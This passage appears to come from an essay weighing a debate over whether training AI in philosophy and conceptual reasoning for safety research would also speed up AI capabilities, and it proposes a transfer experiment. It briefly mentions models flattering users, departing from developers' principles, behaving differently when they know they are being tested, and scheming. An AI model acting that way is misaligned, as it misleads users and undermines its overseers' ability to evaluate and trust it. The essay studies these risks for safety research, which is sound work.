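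Even narrow training may have wide effects. Training on logic problems has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics benchmarks, and chain-of-thought prompting led to reasoning models. The critic also cites RLHF as a cautionary example. Even if a technique improved only philosophical skill, a company could use it to train something else, and might need only a rough description to reproduce the technique.

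Faster progress would also hurt people who need time more than they need capable AI assistants, such as those campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment method or developing ways to verify how companies use their computing power. AI could help with some of this work, but the critic expects companies to have the best models and to use them to argue against a pause.

A defender of the proposals, who helps build datasets for conceptual reasoning, answered this last point in the comments. The defender would train models to assess whether a pause is justified, which should help whichever side is right. Training them to lobby for a pause would be more doubtful. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't make up for any months the campaigners lose.

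The critic also thinks it is hard to hold three beliefs at once:

- Outside researchers can readily improve the conceptual skills that safety research needs, because companies neglect them.
- These skills overlap with the ones that capabilities research needs.
- Outside researchers cannot advance capabilities much, because companies have already made all the easy improvements.

The critic argues that if the work will probably succeed and the skills overlap a lot, some easy improvements to capabilities must remain, which contradicts the third belief. Giving up the first belief means accepting that the work will probably fail, and giving up the third means accepting that it could speed up AI. The remaining option is to deny that the skills overlap much, but the critic doubts that anyone can separate them cleanly.

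### How much an outside team can add

The defender holds versions of all three beliefs and thinks they are compatible, since outsiders can improve the skills that do not overlap. Philosophy and mathematics share some skills, but a model may need others to do philosophy well, or may need help applying its mathematical skills to philosophical questions. The defender compares this with teaching a model to debate ethics in Ainu, a language with few remaining speakers. An Ainu speaker could make the model much better at these debates without making it much better at debating in English, even though the two tasks use mostly the same skills.

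The defender had seen something similar while working on decision theory questions. Two older Claude models sometimes reasoned that an action was better because 0 is greater than 1, though the defender did not remember them making such absurd mistakes elsewhere. A model like this already knows enough arithmetic, so a few examples might teach it to use that knowledge in decision theory without improving its mathematics in other areas. But by August 2026, Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the questions on DTBench correctly, so general progress may have fixed this fault without help from safety researchers.

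The defender expects even less overlap in moral philosophy, because judging what is good, unlike most capabilities research, does not ultimately depend on predicting what will happen. Another commenter asked how a model as skilled at philosophy as a human expert would discover the next major network design. The critic was not very worried about narrow philosophical skill, but worried more about a general ability to reason without ground truth. Researchers use that ability to choose promising directions and invent training methods, long before experiments show whether they were right.

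The defender's other main argument is that safety researchers could make better use of their time elsewhere. Companies already work so hard on making models better at AI research that a small outside team would struggle to add anything. METR's estimate that AI assistance caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests how much progress companies have already made. On this view, the best reason for safety researchers not to train models in this skill is that it would waste their time, and the capabilities externality matters less.

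Suppose 5,000 people are training models to do AI research and 20 are training them to do philosophy. Ten new people would increase the effort on philosophy by 50 per cent, but would increase the effort on AI research by only 0.2 per cent if they joined that group instead. If they work on philosophy and a tenth of what they achieve carries over to AI research, the effect there is equivalent to 0.02 per cent more effort.

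This calculation works for routine contributions, but a new technique could have an effect far out of proportion to the number of people behind it. The defender accepts that techniques tend to generalise, and so prefers to make datasets. For example, philosophers could record their discussions, or researchers could write the prompts and grading instructions needed to apply existing AI feedback methods to philosophy. This preference fits the earlier finding that the harm argument is strong for unusual ideas and fairly weak for routine ones. A collection of rated arguments looks much safer than a new way to train models on questions without checkable answers.

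The defender adds two reasons to worry less about new techniques. Other researchers will probably find any generally useful technique anyway. And a better form of AI feedback might help philosophy more than mathematics or programming, where developers can already use automatic checks that work better. The second reason is only partly reassuring, because capabilities researchers also face many questions that no program can check.

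The defender worries more about improving abilities that would be useful for a takeover and that nobody else is trying to train.

### Whether skill or trust is scarcer

Handing safety research over to AI requires systems that are both good at it and trustworthy. The critic expects general progress to bring the skill but sees no reliable way to make the systems trustworthy, since current models still flatter users and depart from the principles their developers set. So even someone who ignored externalities might do more good by working on alignment directly. One of the critic's examples is studying how models behave when they realise they are being tested.

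Greenblatt and Stastny leave out much of this problem by assuming that developers deal with scheming separately. Their estimates give each side some support. On the default path, they think AI systems that are not aligned, wise or competent enough for the job pose somewhat more risk than scheming. For a careful developer with months to spare, they think scheming probably accounts for most of the remaining risk. Better judgement would therefore address a larger share of the risk at a careless company than at a careful one, but a careless company is also less likely to put safety research first.

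The defender thinks current models are aligned enough for added capability to be useful. The defender says Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful than Opus 4.1 in experimental alignment research, where people can check much of what a model does. The critic is thinking of a later stage, when AI works on important questions and people can no longer check its answers.

Better conceptual reasoning in AI is valuable even if nobody ever defers to AI. Nguyen's team, for example, wanted to build an AI critic that writes good objections to a given argument. A person can often judge an objection on its merits without trusting whoever wrote it, much as a mathematician can check a stranger's proof. But human experts only have time to read so much, which limits the benefit.

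### When companies want the safer method

Supporters of an older argument for accepting capability gains look for methods with a negative alignment tax, meaning methods that make AI both safer and more capable. Even a developer who cares only about capability has a reason to use such methods. Supporters of the newer proposals accept capability gains because AI can use the added skill to do safety research.

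Supporters of this older argument accept that a capability gain from alignment research may not make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. They welcome such a gain only when the safety benefit is inseparable from it, because otherwise companies can keep the capability gain and drop the safety benefit.

That condition is hard to meet for long. Process supervision had a negative alignment tax in mathematics, meaning that it improved performance, yet DeepSeek trained R1 without it. RLHF did spread throughout the industry, but its main limitations remain, so a widely used method may still not solve the problem it was meant for.

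Good judgement in AI might even be a disadvantage to some companies. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that a wise and honest system might tell a company's staff that their employer is being reckless. The company would then have a reason to train that honesty out of the system, or to avoid giving it good judgement in the first place. If they are right, market demand will not produce all the skills that safety research needs, which is an argument for having people outside these companies work on the missing ones.

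### An experiment on transfer

Much of this disagreement is about how far training a model in philosophy improves its ability to do AI research, and researchers could measure this. They could give three copies of one model the same amount of further training, the first on expert ratings of philosophical arguments, the second on unrelated material such as legal history, and the third on AI research tasks. They would then test each copy on new conceptual questions and new research tasks, such as getting the best results from a small model with a fixed amount of computing power.

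Here are two invented sets of results for the research tasks:

| Copy trained on | Gain if little carries over | Gain if much carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | 1 point | 6 points |
| Unrelated material | 1 point | 1 point |
| AI research tasks | 10 points | 10 points |

The second copy shows how much any extra training helps. In the first set of results, philosophy helps no more than legal history, which would support the defender. In the second set, philosophy adds 5 points beyond the effect of extra training, while direct training in AI research adds 9. More than half of the benefit would then have carried over, which would justify the critic's worry about overlap.

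The experiment would show little unless the first copy also got clearly better at conceptual reasoning. Claude Opus 5's score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index has a margin of error of 2.1 points. If two copies had independent margins of that size, the margin for the difference between their scores would be 2.1 × √2, or about 3 points, so a gain of one or two points could easily be chance.

The researchers should repeat the experiment with models of several sizes. From talking to capabilities researchers, the defender has the impression that training on one type of task usually does not generalise far at smaller scales, so a reassuring result from a small model might not hold for a large one. Cooper and colleagues offer a way to measure the conceptual half of the experiment, but the results they announced are for finished models and do not show what additional philosophical training would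 do.

To test whether a company could reuse the training technique for something else, the researchers could give it to a second team and ask them to improve a model's AI research skills as much as possible. Comparing test scores would not reveal this. The critic has said they would change their mind if shown examples of people improving a narrow skill with no more general mechanism behind it. But if the second team succeeded, the experiment would have produced a way to speed up AI. The researchers would need to decide before they start who may see the results, as the critic recommends for all work of this kind.
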